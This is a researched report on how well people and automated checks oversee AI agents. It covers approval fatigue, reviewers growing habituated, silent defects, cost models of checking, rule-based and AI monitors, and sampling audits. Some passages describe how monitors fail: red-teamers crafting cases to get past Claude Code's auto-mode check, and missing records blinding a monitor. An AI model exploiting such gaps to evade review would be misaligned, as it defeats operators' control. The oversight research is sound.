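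Badly designed approval prompts lead people to stop reviewing changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to go through automatically because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a prompt to accept "payment batch 4127" doesn't show the approver what would change in the records.

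A long record of approvals is poor evidence that an agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving. A company that raises its agent's spending limit because managers approved the last 1,000 payments may be relying on approvals that the managers gave without checking carefully.

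Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between reviewers' first and most recent reviews. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

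The agents may have earned some of this trust. Their developers updated them during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly. The drop in comments makes habit a plausible explanation too. A company can tell improvement from habit by independently checking a sample of approved payments. If approvals rise and the sample contains fewer errors, the agent has improved.

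### Errors that look correct

People notice failures that produce a warning much more readily than those that don't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent that returned correct code, code that visibly failed a check, or code with a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and those who missed them were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, while others found evidence of it but misread it.

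The invoice from the invented packaging company, with its forged delivery note, is a silent defect. An approver can carefully check the invoice's arithmetic and due date without checking whether the supplier delivered anything.

A clearer summary of the agent's work may not fix this. In the last of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. The employees saw the agent's steps and screenshots for every answer. For half of the answers, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

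When participants spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 without it. Accuracy was 77.1 percent with the new display and 72.9 percent without it, a difference of only two judgments out of 48. But participants were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it. The study had twelve participants, too few to measure these effects precisely.

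The new display may have misled people because it drew on the agent's reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the display put a green check mark beside the requirement. Participants in the earlier studies often defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's process was reasonable. An approval screen for payments should therefore base its check marks on records the agent can't edit, such as those of the bank or the warehouse.

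Professional experience doesn't always stop people from deferring to AI systems. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had produced it. An adjuster who sees that "the system" valued a roof at $6,500 is in a similar position, although claims handling differs from grading.

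### Court attorneys with four minutes a case

The closest evidence from legal and financial work concerns default judgments, which a court can grant when the person sued doesn't respond. A company that has bought old consumer debts files a request, and court staff check it before a judge approves it. The reviewer's job is much the same as checking an AI agent's changes, although no AI agent prepares the request. A mistake can lead to a deduction from someone's wages.

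*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines how research attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles review default judgments. The attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case and have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds a page. Research assistants who audited the same kind of case took 14.1 minutes.

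The audit covered 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 percent, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. In 10 percent, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32 percent it should have made the company correct its papers first. The people approving these judgments were trained lawyers checking defined requirements, so lack of time explains the errors better than lack of authority or expertise does.

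The researchers then tested 66 law students, giving some of them an AI assistant that assessed each requirement and cited the relevant passage in the file. On average across requirements, students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than those without it. The gains were largest where a reviewer had to search through many pages. Students had more time than court staff, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at four minutes a case. Few review aids have improved both speed and accuracy, and this one may have done so because reviewers could check each recommendation against the original document.

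There is less evidence on how well lawyers review AI's work. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found that New York's rules and guidance depend on careful human review, but that no body of evidence shows how often lawyers catch AI's mistakes. Existing studies mostly measure how often particular tools make mistakes. Williams adds that lawyers can't detect an omission, such as a hospital's lien missing from a settlement breakdown, by reading the output alone.

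### Four hundred approvals a day

If an AI agent sends one approver 400 payments a day, reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes without a break. Thirty seconds is close to the median time with the ledger screen, so it may be enough to read a short request with the facts already assembled, but it isn't enough to open a contract or call a supplier. At the Los Angeles court's four minutes each, the reviews take 26 hours and 40 minutes, which is more than three people can do in a working day. At the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged, they take eight minutes.

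When an agent makes fewer errors, reviewing its work becomes duller but takes just as long. If one payment in 100 is wrong, the approver meets an error about every 50 minutes of reviewing. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the approver meets one every 8 hours and 20 minutes of reviewing, which at this pace means every two and a half days. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. They conclude that when errors are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their effort on correct work, and it costs an organization much more to motivate them to keep looking.

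*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a simple model of how much checking is worthwhile. A reviewer who looks for V minutes finds an error, if there is one, with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. A missed error causes c minutes of later work, and a found one takes R minutes to fix. Checking saves time overall only if the error rate is above κ/(c − R). If an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix and 600 minutes to unwind after a miss, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent.

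Above the threshold, the best checking time grows slowly with the error rate. In the same example, it is about 12 minutes per item when the agent gets one item in ten wrong, and about 50 seconds when it gets one in 100 wrong. In both cases, 0.85 percent of all items go out with an error, because the reviewer checks less when the agent is better. On these assumptions, making errors quicker to find reduces the number that get through. Improving the agent saves time but doesn't reduce that number until the agent is good enough to need no review.

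In the model, a reviewer who thinks the agent is ten times as reliable as it is will miss ten times as many errors, as long as both the true and the believed error rates are above the threshold. That reviewer will also look more efficient to a manager who measures only time.

### Fewer prompts and second reviewers

The 3 hours and 20 minutes in the example would also allow five minutes for each of 40 payments. If the company can use rules outside the model to pick out the 40 that carry most of the risk, it can review those much better in the same time. The others would go out without a person's review, so the company has to be willing to accept the errors among them.

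None of the studies above gave similar reviewers fewer requests and compared the results. Anthropic's figures on long sessions and the higher rejection rate for plans suggest that fewer requests would help. The evidence for better prompts is stronger, because Hossain and colleagues assigned different screens to different groups and measured what each group approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user can recover from an action and requiring extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult.

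None of these experiments had two people review the same request. If two reviewers each had an independent 13.6 percent chance of noticing a dangerous command, at least one would notice it 25 percent of the time. The chance would be lower if they shared a misunderstanding, as Citibank's three approvers of the Revlon payment did. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals, but tested neither.

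In Anthropic's experiment, adding an automated check to human review would have stopped many more dangerous commands. People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, and the automated check blocked 937. People refused only six that the check would have allowed, so adding human review to the check would have raised its total by less than 1 percent, to 943.

### Automated checks and AI reviewers

Ordinary software that enforces a fixed rule has the best measured results, though only for violations that someone can define in advance. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor by having it block actions without asking anyone. They used two small open models as agents. Runs in which the agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 each. Completed legitimate tasks also fell, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106.

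The monitor depends on complete records. In a separate test, it detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When the researchers removed some of the records, it detected far fewer of the violations that built up over several steps. With those records missing, blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7 percent. If a payment system had no record of what an agent did in its email account, its operators would also have to choose between missing violations and blocking legitimate tasks.

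AI reviewers can consider cases that no fixed rule covers. Claude Code's automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, uses a model to judge each action. Its 89 percent block rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious unintended harm appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

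The safety company Apollo Research then attacked the check with cases invented to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. All these tests concern commands that could damage or leak data, and a check trained to detect such commands may not flag an $8,400 payment to the wrong supplier. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally.

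Checking documents is harder. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0 percent. These figures imply that about six in ten warnings were false alarms. A lawyer who receives that many false alarms has to check every warning or will learn to ignore them. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

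An AI reviewer can also miss errors because it has been told that the drafting agent is more reliable than it is. Lijo had one model draft short briefs, each containing nine figures from companies' securities filings, and another check them. When the reviewer was given the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5 percent of briefs. A company that tells its AI reviewer how reliable the drafting agent is could therefore cause the same overconfidence that people develop on their own. It would be safer to specify which figures the reviewer must check every time.

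### When a sample is enough

Sampling can show whether an agent is accurate enough to work with less review. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below Lijo's threshold of about 0.85 percent, a company has to audit 352 items and find no errors. In general, the required sample size is k = ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − q), or roughly 3/q, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. The $20,000 payment in the earlier example could skip a $10 review only if it was more than 99.8 percent likely to be correct, and showing that would take an error-free sample of about 1,500 payments.

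A company that pays 400 invoices a day can collect a sample of 352 in one day, but should spread the sample over a longer period to include unusual suppliers and month-end work. A law firm that settles 20 cases a year would need more than 17 years to collect that many. Sampling also works only if the auditor reliably recognizes errors, so a quick look at 352 payments by the person who approved them proves very little.

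Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested a more flexible use of sampling. A second model scores a trial set of AI answers, and experts then grade them. A statistical procedure sets the minimum score an answer needs for release without review, and answers that score lower go to a person. This limits the error rate among answers released without review to a level the organization has chosen.

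They applied it to questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5 percent. As the number of graded answers grew, the share that the system could release rose from 2.5 to 24.17 percent, which left about three-quarters of the questions for people to handle. About 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the error limit or released at most 1.3 percent of answers.

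A finance department would need to adapt the method, because it counts every error equally. Ten mistaken $40 payments would count as ten errors, and a mistaken $1 million payment would count as one. Sampling small and large payments separately would help, but a company may make too few large payments for an adequate sample.
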